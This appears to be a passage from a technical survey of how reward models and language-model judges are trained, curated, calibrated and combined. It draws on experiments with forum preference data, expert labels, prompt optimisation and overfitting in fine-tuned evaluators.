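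The most plausible explanation is that forum voters and the test labellers have different preferences, beyond length and formatting. A side experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this. Their evaluators picked the best of 256 answers to each question, and the picks were scored on two benchmarks that use language models as judges. Arena-Hard instructs its judge to value helpful, relevant and concise answers, and scores there kept improving up to 10 million pairs. AlpacaEval asks only for the best output from a human perspective, and the 72B model did best there after training on 600,000 pairs. More forum data seems to help as long as the test favours the same qualities as forum voters.

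### Curated and uncurated pairs

Liu and colleagues worked with public preference datasets, starting from a seed set of about 80,000 pairs. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs produced a reward model no better than one trained on the seed set alone. With about 290,000 curated pairs, a model with 8 billion weights had a higher average score across six benchmarks than the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion.

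The 12 million pairs were useless either because many of the labels were systematically wrong or because the pairs reflected preferences that do not raise benchmark scores. Random errors could not have made them useless. Even with 40% of the labels flipped at random, the pairs should have been as informative as about 480,000 clean pairs, several times the size of the seed set.

The curation had two stages. The first ran for eight rounds and covered about a million pairs:

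1. A language model described each pair. It noted the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what a good answer would need, and it wrote a guideline for judging that particular pair.
2. Annotators judged a portion of the pairs with these notes in front of them. They could search the web, consult language models and have code run, but they had to make the final decision themselves. The researchers kept these "gold" pairs for checking the reward model.
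3. The researchers trained a reward model on a larger "silver" set, which language models had labelled, and tested it on the gold pairs.
4. For each gold pair that the reward model got wrong, they retrieved eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. For correct predictions they retrieved fewer, for example four at 60% confidence and one at 90%.
5. Several language models labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar gold pairs as examples in the prompt, and the researchers combined their verdicts. These pairs joined the silver set for the next round.

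The second stage used no human labour. A pair was kept if its existing label matched the preference predicted by the first stage's reward model. Otherwise, the researchers used language models to decide whether to keep it. They also trained a separate reward model on only the human-checked pairs and used it as a further filter. The final version kept 26 million of 40 million pairs. Reversing the labels of rejected pairs and adding them back improved the results further, which suggests that many of those labels were backwards, at least by the standard of the benchmarks.

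Human judgement contributed most of the gain. In a test of the first round, filtering the new pairs with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples raised the score by 0.9 points compared with showing them none.

The model also improved more when annotators worked more carefully. The seed model scored 71.0. Adding pairs from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score to 71.4. The score was 72.1 when annotators also had the notes, and 74.2 when they followed the full protocol, which included search and other tools. The annotators worked on a different subset of pairs each time, and differences between the subsets could account for up to 0.6 points. The true benefit of quick reading may therefore be zero, but the 3.2-point gain from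 the full protocol is clearly real. This is a good reason for a developer with a fixed number of expert hours to collect fewer, slower judgements.

A drawback of filtering is that it can teach an evaluator the preferences of the model used as the filter, as Wang and colleagues showed with their forum data. They scored StackExchange pairs with an existing reward model and trained separate evaluators on the pairs where its ranking matched the votes and the pairs where it didn't. On RewardBench, a common test for reward models, the evaluator trained on the strongest disagreements was right only 16% of the time. Reversing all its choices would give 84%, about the same as training on the agreements. This is expected because every label in the first group matches the reward model's ranking and every label in the second group reverses it, so an evaluator can learn that ranking from either group.

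That may be an improvement when the data is poor. The same kind of filtering raised the RewardBench score of a model trained on Quora votes from 69.0 to 85.4, but raised the StackExchange model's score only from 84.4 to 84.9. Such filtering would be a bad way to clean expert labels, because the pairs where experts disagree with existing evaluators are the main reason to hire experts.

### Label quality and preference strength

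In earlier experiments, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) varied the quality and quantity of labels separately (*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*). They used an existing reward model in place of human annotators and made it err at controlled rates. They trained small evaluators on text representations from language models with 2 to 8 billion weights, and measured the quality of the answer each evaluator picked out of 500.

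One experiment used 40,000 simulated labels and varied the error rate from 5% to 38%. Bradley–Terry training did best when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. At higher error rates it deteriorated faster than a cruder method, which labels every chosen answer "good" and every rejected answer "bad" and trains an ordinary classifier. The classifier also improved more consistently as the number of labels rose from 5,000 to 40,000 at a fixed error rate. The simulated annotators erred mainly on close pairs. Real annotators can also be confidently wrong about easy pairs, so the results probably understate the harm from labeling errors.

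The choice of pairs could matter more than the number of labels. When Sun and colleagues paired the two middle-ranked answers out of ten for each question, 40,000 labels often failed to produce a useful evaluator. Pairing answers to different questions solved the problem in simulation. It is hard to see how experts could label such pairs, since they would have to decide whether a good answer about tax law is better than a good answer about chemistry.

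The forum data gives little support for discarding close pairs on the grounds that they are less informative. Wang and colleagues trained separate models on pairs that differed by one or two net votes and on pairs that differed by eleven or more. Training on the wide-margin pairs gave a score 5 points higher on RewardBench but 4 points lower on another benchmark, RM-Bench.

Keeping the weak preferences but marking them as weak works better. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tested this on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowd workers of varying expertise compared answers to 5,323 prompts, with four judgements per pair. The method ranks comparisons by strength, with unanimous verdicts above three-to-one verdicts, and trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger score gaps.

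The loss treats the ranking as a series of draws. At each step, the chance of drawing a comparison is proportional to exp(gap), and a dummy comparison with a gap of 0 has to come last. Suppose the model gives the unanimous pair a gap of 2 and the split pair a gap of 0.5. The chance of drawing the unanimous pair first is

exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0.5) + 1) = 74%,

and the chance of then drawing the split pair before the dummy is exp(0.5) / (exp(0.5) + 1), or 62%. The whole ranking has a probability of 46%. If the model had the two gaps the wrong way round, the probability would be only 14%, so training pushes the model towards the right order of strength as well as the right winners. With a single comparison in the list, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry loss.

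The method matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training on the RewardBench 2 benchmark with about 30% fewer pairs when it used agreement among the four annotators to measure preference strength. With all the pairs, it scored 3.0 points higher. Using annotators' own ratings of their preference as slight or clear helped by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Using response time did not help, possibly because the annotators were also answering other questions about each pair.

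The 30% saving is in the number of pairs, but each pair needed four judgements to measure agreement. A developer who already has several votes per pair should use them in this way. Whether it is worth collecting several votes per pair for this purpose depends on how else the same annotation effort could be used.

### Ten labels on each pair or ten times as many pairs

In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned judges to state the probability that answer B is better than answer A. They used two training sets of 50,000 labels each, one with 5,000 prompts and ten labels per prompt, the other with 50,000 prompts and one label per prompt. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash supplied the labels, playing a randomly chosen persona each time so that its verdicts would vary. The researchers tested the judges on 1,000 further prompts with ten labels each.

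| Base model | Training data | Training method | Agreement with majority | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 5,000 × 10 | Supervised | 83.1% | 0.097 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50,000 × 1 | Reinforcement, Brier | 87.1% | 0.088 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50,000 × 1 | Reinforcement, log | 85.5% | 0.114 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5,000 × 10 | Supervised | 82.6% | 0.134 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 50,000 × 1 | Reinforcement, Brier | 85.8% | 0.102 |
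| Qwen-2.5-7B | 50,000 × 1 | Reinforcement, log | 82.4% | 0.147 |

Li and colleagues conclude that a wider range of prompts helps more than cleaner labels. This agrees with the theoretical argument for collecting one vote on each of many pairs, but the experiment is weaker evidence than it appears because the training method changed along with the data. Judges with ten labels per prompt learned to output the observed share of votes, while those with one label per prompt learned by reinforcement, with a reward that depended on how close their predicted probability was to the label.

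The table shows how much the method matters. Replacing the Brier reward with a logarithmic one on the same 50,000 labels lowered agreement by 1.6 points for Gemma and 3.3 for Qwen. With the logarithmic reward, Qwen did no better when trained on 50,000 prompts than on 5,000. Training on both datasets with the Brier reward would have been a fairer test.

The advantage also looks smaller on human labels. Li and colleagues tested the same judges on PandaLM, a set of about 1,000 pairs, each judged by three human experts. The judges trained with the Brier reward agreed with the expert majority on 73.2% of pairs for Gemma and 73.0% for Qwen. Supervised judges that wrote out their reasoning first reached 72.5% and 71.9%, differences too small to separate the two methods with about 1,000 pairs. Supervised judges that gave no reasoning reached 68.6% and 70.3%, and only the Gemma judge was clearly behind.

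Without fine-tuning, Gemma agreed with the majority 80.7% of the time, based on the probabilities it assigned to "A" and "B". Fine-tuning on the 50,000 labels improved its choices, but rescaling the original model's probabilities with a single fitted number reduced its calibration error to 0.083, lower than that of any fine-tuned version.

### How far the counts carry over to experts

Nearly all of these counts come from labels that differ from an expert's. Each label in Edu-QuRating is a probability that the researchers read from the language model. In a check on 500 samples, these probabilities came within 0.03, on average, of the share the researchers got by asking the model repeatedly, and each replaced about 20 calls. An expert gives a single verdict, which gives much less information about how close the pair is, so matching 200,000 of those labels could take more than 200,000 expert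 votes. But a panel of experts usually covers one field instead of the whole web, so the evaluator has less to learn. The experiments don't show which effect is larger.

Methods that save labels in simulation can also fail with real people. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) presents a method for choosing the most informative pairs to label, which did as well as or better than its rivals on most of 12 simulated control tasks. With labels from crowd workers, none of the tested methods learned the preferences well, and none did better by choosing pairs than by picking them at random. A possible reason, according to the paper, is that crowd workers have different preferences, while the simulated annotator always applied the same one. An expert panel is probably more consistent than a crowd but less consistent than a simulated annotator.

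A second experiment by Wang and colleagues gives the best evidence that a few thousand careful labels can be enough. They took a 72B model, with or without prior training on the forum votes, and fine-tuned it on one of three smaller datasets: HelpSteer2, UltraFeedback or RLHFlow, a large public mixture. The table gives accuracy after adjusting for style.

| Fine-tuning data | Chatbot Arena votes, without forum stage | With forum stage | Maths answers, without forum stage | With forum stage |
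|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | 64.8% | 66.7% | 69.9% | 77.2% |
| UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | 65.1% | 66.9% | 72.8% | 78.2% |
| RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs | 68.1% | 68.9% | 79.4% | 83.0% |

A model fine-tuned on 7,000 carefully labelled pairs after the forum stage scored higher on both tests than one fine-tuned on 100,000 pairs without it. The forum stage helped most where fine-tuning data was scarcest, adding 7 points in maths with HelpSteer2 and fewer than 4 with RLHFlow. The rows are not a true learning curve, because the datasets differ in quality and in who labelled them. Still, the pattern suggests that developers should first use cheap comparisons to teach general knowledge of good and bad answers, then fine-tune on expert ones.

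Kaufmann and colleagues trained on subsets of MultiPref's human labels, which provides the closest thing here to a learning curve for experts, though the annotators were crowd workers with mixed expertise. A developer with a few thousand expert comparisons can produce a more relevant curve by fitting the evaluator to a quarter, a half and all of them, and testing each version on the same held-out judgements. If accuracy is still rising between the half and the full set, more labels are probably worth buying. If it has levelled off, it makes sense to try a stronger base model before concluding that more expert labels won't help, because a stronger base model raised accuracy in Edu-QuRating without any new labels.

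## Experiments with tens or hundreds of expert labels

Eighty expert labels are too few to retrain a language model safely. A developer can still use them, without changing the judge's weights, to decide which criteria to score, how much each should count, which worked examples to put in the prompt, or how to convert the judge's scores to the experts' scale.

Fitting only a few weights takes fewer labels because, in the bound for linear rewards, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of fitted weights. Eighty labels for five weights is 16 per weight. At that ratio, a last layer with 4,096 weights would need about 65,000 labels.

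However, the labels can only bring out distinctions the judge already makes. If the judge gives sound and flawed proofs the same scores on every criterion, reweighting the criteria won't separate them, and fine-tuning on thousands of pairs may be the only remedy.

### Weighting criteria with about 80 labels

Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, build an evaluator in four steps:

1. A language model writes 17 candidate measures for the task: ten single criteria, five detailed rubrics and two judge prompts tuned on labelled examples.
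2. A search over short descriptions of these candidates and of 48 existing text measures keeps the 30 that look most relevant.
3. All 30 measures score the labelled outputs. A regression weights them by how well they track the human labels, keeps the five with the largest weights and fits those five again. It then drops any generated measure with a negative weight, since the language model wrote each one to rise with quality.
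4. A report lists the chosen measures with their weights and correlations, so that a person can check them.

The regression, called partial least squares, first rescales every measure to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then finds the weighted sum that varies most closely with the labels. In the version used here, each weight is proportional to that measure's own correlation with the labels, so three measures with correlations of 0.4, 0.3 and 0 get weights of 0.8, 0.6 and 0. One more number converts the weighted sum to the scale of the labels. Ordinary regression has to separate the effects of overlapping measures, and a few dozen labels are too few to do that reliably for 30 measures.

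Ryan and colleagues tested the result on five tasks using Kendall's correlation, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a correlation of 0.3 means the rankings agree on 65% of pairs. The table shows the results with Qwen3-32B as the underlying model. The plain judge received the instructions originally written for the human annotators. The "model-chosen weights" come from a method that asks a language model to choose three criteria and their weights, with no human labels.

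| Task | Human label | Plain judge | Model-chosen weights | AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences | Rating, 1–100 | 0.294 | 0.042 | 0.316 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | Rating, 1–5 | 0.334 | 0.260 | 0.342 |
| Product descriptions | Thumbs up or down | 0.272 | 0.232 | 0.382 |
| Code completion | Accepted or rejected | 0.025 | 0.071 | 0.145 |
| Travel planning | Rating, 1–5 | 0.276 | 0.353 | 0.365 |

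AutoMetrics has the highest correlation on every task, but the gains on the first two tasks are tiny. Its gains over the plain judge are largest on code completion and product descriptions. Ryan and colleagues put the gain on product descriptions at 33.4%, although the two correlations they report differ by 40% and the confidence intervals overlap. On code completion, the plain judge was nearly useless, but the best existing measure reached a correlation of 0.138 without any new criteria. With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, AutoMetrics beat the plain judge on four tasks, but on travel planning, which had the fewest training labels (37), its correlation was −0.034 against the plain judge's 0.199.

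Splitting quality into criteria doesn't help much by itself. With weights set by the language model, the combined criteria did worse than the plain judge on three of the five tasks.

Ryan and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model on the training data, and its correlation stayed below 0.08 on four tasks. This is weak evidence for fitting something smaller, because they trained the model for only three passes in batches of 16, which comes to about a dozen updates on the two smallest datasets.

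On the three datasets large enough to test, performance levelled off at about 80 labels. With fewer, the results depended heavily on which examples were in the training set, largely because of chance correlations. Among 30 measures unrelated to each other or to the labels, the largest correlation with the labels is typically about 0.26 with 80 labels and about 0.52 with 20. With so few labels, a useless measure can easily displace a useful one, so Ryan and colleagues leave out the 48 existing measures when there are fewer than 80 labels.

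The plateau is partly a limit of the method, because once the weights on five measures have settled, more labels barely change them. All five tasks used ratings or yes/no signals, so the figure of 80 does not refer to expert comparisons. To use comparisons instead, a developer could take the difference between the two outputs' scores on each measure and fit the weights with the Bradley–Terry loss.

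The labels also have to come from varied tasks. In another experiment, Ryan and colleagues fitted criteria for an airline's customer-service agent using 200 labelled attempts, but these covered only 25 tasks, with eight attempts at each. An automatic check of success replaced human labels. Two of the five chosen criteria had negative weights, so the software removed them. Ryan and colleagues warn that criteria fitted to many examples from few sources can reflect artefacts of the dataset instead of quality. For example, a criterion might reward mentioning refunds because the refund tasks happened to be easy. They advise having a domain expert review the criteria, because the automatic filter misses some of these artefacts.

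The three remaining criteria were still useful. Optimising the agent against them raised its success rate on 25 new tasks from 60% to 72%. Optimising against the automatic check gave 68%, which is not reliably different from 72%.

Changing the underlying model means fitting again, because criteria produced with one model work less well when another model applies them.

### Learning a prompt or a memory from corrections

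Experts' corrections can also change the judge's prompt. GEPA, which Agrawal and colleagues introduced in 2025, runs the judge on labelled cases and has a language model read the mistakes and rewrite the prompt. GEPA keeps the prompts that do well and revises them again. MemAlign, published by the Mosaic Research Team in 2026, instead uses the corrections to build a memory of general lessons and individual cases, and adds the relevant ones to the prompt for each new case.

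*VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026) compared the two with simpler methods. Three clinicians and three peer-support workers labelled the same 30 messages containing indirect expressions of distress or self-harm. They recorded the writer's apparent intent, the message's purpose and the kinds of response it called for. The researchers fitted a separate judge to each person, using 24 messages at a time and testing on the other six.

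The F1 score in the table falls when a judge misses labels or adds wrong ones, and a perfect score is 1. Overlap is the number of labels that two people or judges in the same group share, divided by the number that at least one of them used.

| Method | Peer support, F1 | Peer support, overlap | Clinicians, F1 | Clinicians, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest labelled case | 0.520 | – | 0.514 | – |
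| Rubric only | 0.632 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 1.000 |
| Worked examples | 0.639 | 0.734 | 0.671 | 0.707 |
| GEPA | 0.623 | 0.796 | 0.604 | 0.639 |
| MemAlign | 0.659 | 0.581 | 0.704 | 0.560 |
| MemAlign, cascaded | 0.687 | 0.577 | 0.658 | 0.578 |
| The practitioners | – | 0.507 | – | 0.545 |

The best method improves on worked examples by only 0.048 for peer-support workers and 0.033 for clinicians. GEPA does worse than worked examples in both groups, and slightly worse than the rubric alone for peer-support workers. The cascaded version of MemAlign is the best method for one group but does worse than worked examples for the other. With 30 messages, these differences could easily be due to chance. Tan and colleagues also chose the winners using the test results in the table, so the winning scores are probably slightly too high.

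The overlap figures are better evidence for memory. A judge with only a rubric gives the same answers whichever practitioner it is meant to imitate, so its overlap is 1. With MemAlign, the judges differ from one another almost as much as the practitioners do. But they may not differ on the same messages as the practitioners, which F1 scores of about 0.7 would easily allow.

### Rescaling scores on human-scored anchors

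If a judge is consistently too generous, the obvious remedy is to have people score some outputs, called anchors, and fit a line that converts the judge's scores to theirs:

new score = a × judge's score + b.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, found that linearly rescaling a judge's scores did harm with fewer than about 40 to 80 anchors (the human-scored answers used to fit the line), even though a line has only two numbers to fit. They tested two fine-tuned judges of medical answers in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, fitting a separate line for each of four criteria: clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. They then measured the correlation with human scores on other answers, pooling the four criteria. With fewer than about 40 anchors, the confidence interval for that correlation included zero. More anchors helped, but one of the judges never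 did better than it had without rescaling.

A line with a positive slope cannot change how a judge ranks outputs on a single criterion, but two kinds of fitting error can still do harm. If the fitted slope is negative, it reverses the ranking. If the slopes and offsets are wrong by different amounts on different criteria, the pooled scores are no longer comparable across criteria.

Negative slopes are likely enough to matter here because the judges were weak, with correlations of about 0.15 before rescaling. At that correlation, a fitted slope has the wrong sign about 26% of the time with 20 anchors, 17% with 40 and 9% with 80. At a correlation of 0.5, it has the wrong sign about 1% of the time with 20 anchors, so the threshold of 40 to 80 anchors probably doesn't apply to better judges. A developer can also require the slope to be positive, or keep it close to 1 unless the anchors give strong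 evidence for a different value.

Putting human-scored examples in the prompt worked better than rescaling. A fine-tuned version of Sarvam-M, a language model built for Indian languages, reached a correlation of 0.184 with three examples in its prompt, higher than rescaling achieved with any number of anchors. The original Sarvam-M also reached 0.184 with examples, up from 0.106 without them. The fine-tuned version improved on all four criteria, whereas examples alone left completeness unchanged. Examples barely helped Aya-Expanse, another multilingual model, raising its correlation from 0.011 to 0.019.

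### Combining several judges

Averaging several judges' scores takes no human labels, but it only removes errors that the judges don't share. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this with five judges on questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people scored each answer. The table shows correlations with the average of two of those people's scores, calculated from the angles that the researchers report.

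| Criterion | One judge | Average of five judges | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

On task quality, which has checkable answers, the average of five judges agreed with the two people better than the third person did. On the other two criteria it did not, and the researchers' extrapolation suggests that no number of similar judges would be enough. The judges shared errors, so their agreement was poor evidence that they were right.

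With labels, a developer can learn how much weight to give each judge. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025), Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues combined ten judges, each with its own rubric. They used 2,000 labelled answers and kept a fifth for testing. A language model playing 14 personas, such as a student or a chief executive, supplied the labels. The best single judge explained 35% of the variation in the labels, and the plain average of all ten explained 50%. A fitted linear rescaling raised the best of these results to 54%, and a small neural network trained to combine the ten scores reached 58%.

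More than half the improvement over the plain average therefore came from the rescaling. Learning how to combine the judges added only about three percentage points, even with 1,600 training labels, so 80 labels would probably not be enough to show a benefit. However, when Sprejer and colleagues distorted the judges' scales, for example by making every judge too harsh, the plain average lost up to 40% of its explanatory power, while the learned combinations stayed fairly stable.

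It might seem sensible to discard the least accurate judges before combining the rest. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, argues that developers should keep them if labelled data can show how far to trust them. Suppose the judges make independent errors and judge k is right with probability p_k. The best rule then adds up their votes, with a weight for each judge of

log( p_k / (1 − p_k) ).

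A judge that is right 70% of the time has a weight of 0.85, and one that is right 30% of the time is just as useful, because its weight of −0.85 reverses its vote. Only a judge at exactly 50% contributes nothing. Li also proves that, with the correct weights, adding a judge can never make the best achievable probabilities worse, but the gain from a weak judge can be very small. In Li's bound on the error rate, it takes 25 judges with 60% accuracy to match one with 90%.

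In practice the developer has to estimate the weights. The ideal weight for a judge with 55% accuracy is 0.20, but with 80 labels the standard error of the estimate is about 0.22, so a large panel of such judges would add mostly noise. Shared errors make the problem worse, because the formula treats judges as independent even when they make the same mistakes. With tens of labels, it makes sense to keep a weak judge only if its errors seem to differ from those of the others, and to shrink its weight strongly towards zero.

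Li's results on four benchmarks, which seem to favour keeping every judge, are hard to trust. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs with objectively correct answers, the final calibration step raised accuracy on held-out pairs from 74.1% to 99.9%. That step only adjusts a single combined probability, so it should not be able to correct almost every mistake. Most likely, nearly all the correct answers had the same label in the data, so the calibration step could succeed by always choosing that label. The theoretical argument doesn't depend on these results.

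### Putting different tasks on one scale

Comparison scores from different tasks share no scale, a problem that the painting study solved with expert ratings. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, use a rubric of yes/no questions instead. They score documents by their relevance to a search query, and the method has three stages:

1. A judge compares the documents for each query in groups of ten, and a Bradley–Terry fit turns its preferences into scores.
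2. The judge answers five questions about each document, from whether the topic is related to the query to whether the document treats the topic in depth.
3. A statistical model finds the stretch and shift for each query that best reconcile its scores with the yes/no answers.

The model comes from item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students through their answers to common questions. Here the documents are the students. If document i has a comparison score of θ_i on query j, the probability that it passes criterion c is

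1 / (1 + exp(−γ_c(τ_j θ_i + α_j − β_c))).

Each criterion has a difficulty β_c and a sharpness γ_c that are the same for all queries. Each query has its own stretch τ_j and shift α_j. Because τ_j must be positive, the order of documents within a query never changes. On one collection of queries, the criterion "directly answers the question" had a difficulty of 0.71. A document with a calibrated score of 0.71 therefore has a 50% chance of meeting that criterion, whatever the query. The same document has a 98% chance of meeting the criterion for topical relevance and a 9% chance of meeting the one for depth.

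The stretch varied about threefold between queries, so the same gap in comparison scores could mean a large difference in relevance on one query and a small one on another.

To test the method, Schmidt and colleagues collected 7,080 grades from 46 paid annotators, each with at least a bachelor's degree in the subject. Calibration raised the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.538 to 0.795. The calibrated scores of individual documents tracked the grades about as closely as a second group of annotators did.

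A language model made all the comparisons and answered all the rubric questions, so the fit used no human labels. The model gave 486,750 yes/no answers on one collection. Experts could answer the same kind of questions, but every new task adds two numbers to estimate, so 80 expert answers would cover only a few tasks. It is more practical to have a model answer the rubric and use the expert labels to check the result.

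### Overfitting by choosing among prompts

A developer can overfit a prompt, even though it has no numerical weights to fit, by testing many versions on the same labels and keeping the best. Suppose a developer tests 100 prompts on 80 expert comparisons, and the prompts' true accuracies average 70% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Chance adds an error to each measured accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 5 points. If these errors are independent, the winning prompt will score about 84%, but its true accuracy will be only about 72%.

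Real prompts tend to succeed and fail on the same pairs, which makes comparisons between them more reliable. If that halves the chance variation, the winner appears to be about 78% accurate but is really about 73% accurate, so most of the apparent gain still disappears on new data. The same thing happens when a developer repeatedly checks a rubric's mistakes and edits it, even if they don't count the earlier drafts as separate versions. Automatic optimisers such as GEPA make this more likely because they can try hundreds of versions without anyone keeping count.

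The remedy is to choose the prompt with some labels and measure its accuracy with others. Ryan and colleagues did this by making all their design decisions on a development set, without using the test set. With only 80 labels, a developer can use cross-validation and repeat the whole search within each fold, so that no prompt is tested on labels used to choose it. Cross-validating only the winning prompt does not solve the problem, because the same labels were already used to choose it.

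Some rubrics are more sensitive to such choices than others. Schmidt and colleagues tested fifteen alternatives to their rubric on a collection with official relevance grades. None reversed a clear difference between two search systems unless its criteria ignored the query, were all very easy, or were all very hard. This is reassuring for rubrics with a sensible spread of difficulty, but the study tested comparisons between systems, not agreement with experts on individual cases.

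*Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND study by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), compared five ways of grading open-ended answers, using five language models and four benchmarks with expert grades. The simplest method gives the judge a single rubric and asks for a score. It reduced error most consistently, by 9 to 25 percentage points, and in several cases was at least as accurate as non-expert human graders. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria consistently did worse. Metaprompting, in which a language model helps write the grading prompt, and automatic prompt optimisation also did worse, often because they added noise or overfitted synthetic validation data.

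These results concern scores for single answers, and a prompt optimised on real expert labels might do better than one optimised on synthetic data. Still, GEPA also failed to beat worked examples with the clinicians and peer-support workers, which supports the same conclusion. A developer with a few dozen labels should probably start with one clear rubric and some worked examples, and switch to a more elaborate method only if it does better on labels not used to choose it.

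## Experiments on overfitting in fine-tuned evaluators

Fine-tuning can overfit much more than a search over prompts, because it adjusts millions or billions of weights. A large language model can memorise the verdict on every pair in a set of a few thousand, including the experts' mistakes.

Once the evaluator orders every training pair correctly, training can still reduce the loss by widening the gaps between scores. A correctly ordered pair has a loss of 0.31 if the gap is 1, 0.05 if it is 3 and 0.007 if it is 5. On new pairs, wider gaps increase the loss from each mistake. If an evaluator picks the expert's choice on 75% of held-out pairs and always leaves the same gap between the two scores, its average loss on those pairs is 0.56 with a gap of 1, 0.80 with a gap of 3 and 1.26 with a gap of 5.

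| Score gap | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 75% | 75% | 0.56 |
| 3 | 95% | 75% | 0.80 |
| 5 | 99% | 75% | 1.26 |

The held-out loss more than doubles while accuracy stays the same, because the evaluator becomes overconfident. Rescaling the scores corrects the overconfidence, but it can't help an evaluator that relies on a cue that happened to distinguish the preferred responses in the training pairs, such as length, layout or the style of a particular language model.

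### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (*What do Reward Models Memorize?*, 2026) trained the same small model 25 times on different subsets of the same data to find out which pairs a reward model memorises. Each pair was in 20 subsets and missing from five. If the model predicts the preference well only when the pair is in its training set, it has memorised that pair instead of learning a rule that covers it.

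PRISM, one of the two datasets, has about 58,000 pairs of answers from 21 language models. The strongest predictor of the reward model's behaviour was which language model wrote each answer. The reward model had learned that some language models usually win, and it had to memorise the cases where they lost. It also favoured longer answers on unseen pairs and memorised the exceptions, including some pairs where a one-word answer won.

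In the other dataset, Community, all the answers to a prompt came from one model, so that cue was missing. The reward model instead did worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these people came from a separate second wave of recruitment, and Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between their English or choice of topics and those of other users. They concluded that the reward model was memorising a trait of this group.

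The reward models also used much of their capacity to fit easy pairs. The more strongly a person preferred one answer, the better the model did on that pair after training on it, but its performance on unseen pairs hardly changed. Widening the score gap between the answers in an obvious pair reliably lowers the training loss but teaches the model little. These results are associations, and estimates from five held-out runs per pair are noisy, but a larger model led to the same conclusions.

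### A cue that held-out data can share

Testing an evaluator on new tasks does not reveal that it relies on a cue if the test set contains the same cue. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) gives an extreme example. Its judges read a record of an AI agent's actions and identify the step where the agent went wrong, so the labels mark errors instead of preferences. The benchmark's creators planted an error in each of 311 runs of a text game. In all but one run, the agent's written reasoning happened to stop at the faulty step.

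Judges fine-tuned on these runs found the error 99.7% to 100% of the time on tasks they had not trained on. GPT-4.1, without fine-tuning, found it 59% of the time. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error, accuracy fell by 31 and 36 points for the fine-tuned judges with 8 billion parameters, and by 98 and 99 points for those with 1.5 billion. It fell by at most 9 points for judges without fine-tuning.

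A developer can run the same kind of test on a preference evaluator without collecting new labels. If adding headings to the worse of two answers often reverses the verdict, the evaluator is relying on layout.

### The cross-tests of 2024

Early fine-tuned judges seemed to match GPT-4 mostly on test sets built in the same way as their training data. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four of these judges on one another's test sets. JudgeLM, PandaLM and Auto-J were trained to choose between two answers, and Auto-J could also grade single answers. Prometheus was trained only to grade single answers.

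| Judge | JudgeLM's pairs | PandaLM's pairs | Correlation with Prometheus's grades | Pairs with misleading style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | 82% | 68% | 0.40 | 23–47% |
| PandaLM | 66% | 69% | 0.42 | 17–43% |
| Auto-J | 78% | 72% | 0.61 | 21–47% |
| Prometheus | 25% | 29% | 0.86 | 17–33% |
| GPT-4 | 84% | 76% | 0.74 | 64–77% |

Changing the format hurt performance the most. Prometheus performed very poorly when asked to choose between two answers, but reached 54% and 45% when it graded each answer separately and the researchers compared the grades. Changing the dataset mattered less, and Auto-J even beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test.

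The last column covers four sets of pairs in which the wrong answer is more fluent, longer or otherwise more polished. The fine-tuned judges scored below the 50% expected from random guessing, so they systematically favored the polished wrong answers.

The fine-tuned evaluators had also stopped responding to instructions. Asking Auto-J and Prometheus to assess a particular quality, such as factual accuracy, gave about the same results as their usual prompts. Adding worked examples lowered JudgeLM's accuracy on its own test from 82% to 69%. Huang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had turned general language models into classifiers for one task. A much simpler classifier trained on JudgeLM's data supported this conclusion, scoring 81% on the same test.

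### What broader training changed

Later developers trained judges on many formats at once. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 2.5 million examples covering five tasks: comparing two answers, finding the faulty step in a solution, checking an answer against a reference, checking an answer without one, and rating a single answer. They used these examples to train two judges, called FARE, with 8 and 20 billion parameters. The judge wrote four evaluations of each example. If any reached the correct verdict, the researchers kept one of those and trained the judge on it. They then repeated the process with a new batch of examples.

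This largely fixed the problem with formats. Single ratings were the rarest task in the training data, yet the larger FARE judge's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.65 and 0.62 on two chat benchmarks, compared with 0.35 and 0.30 for Auto-J's.

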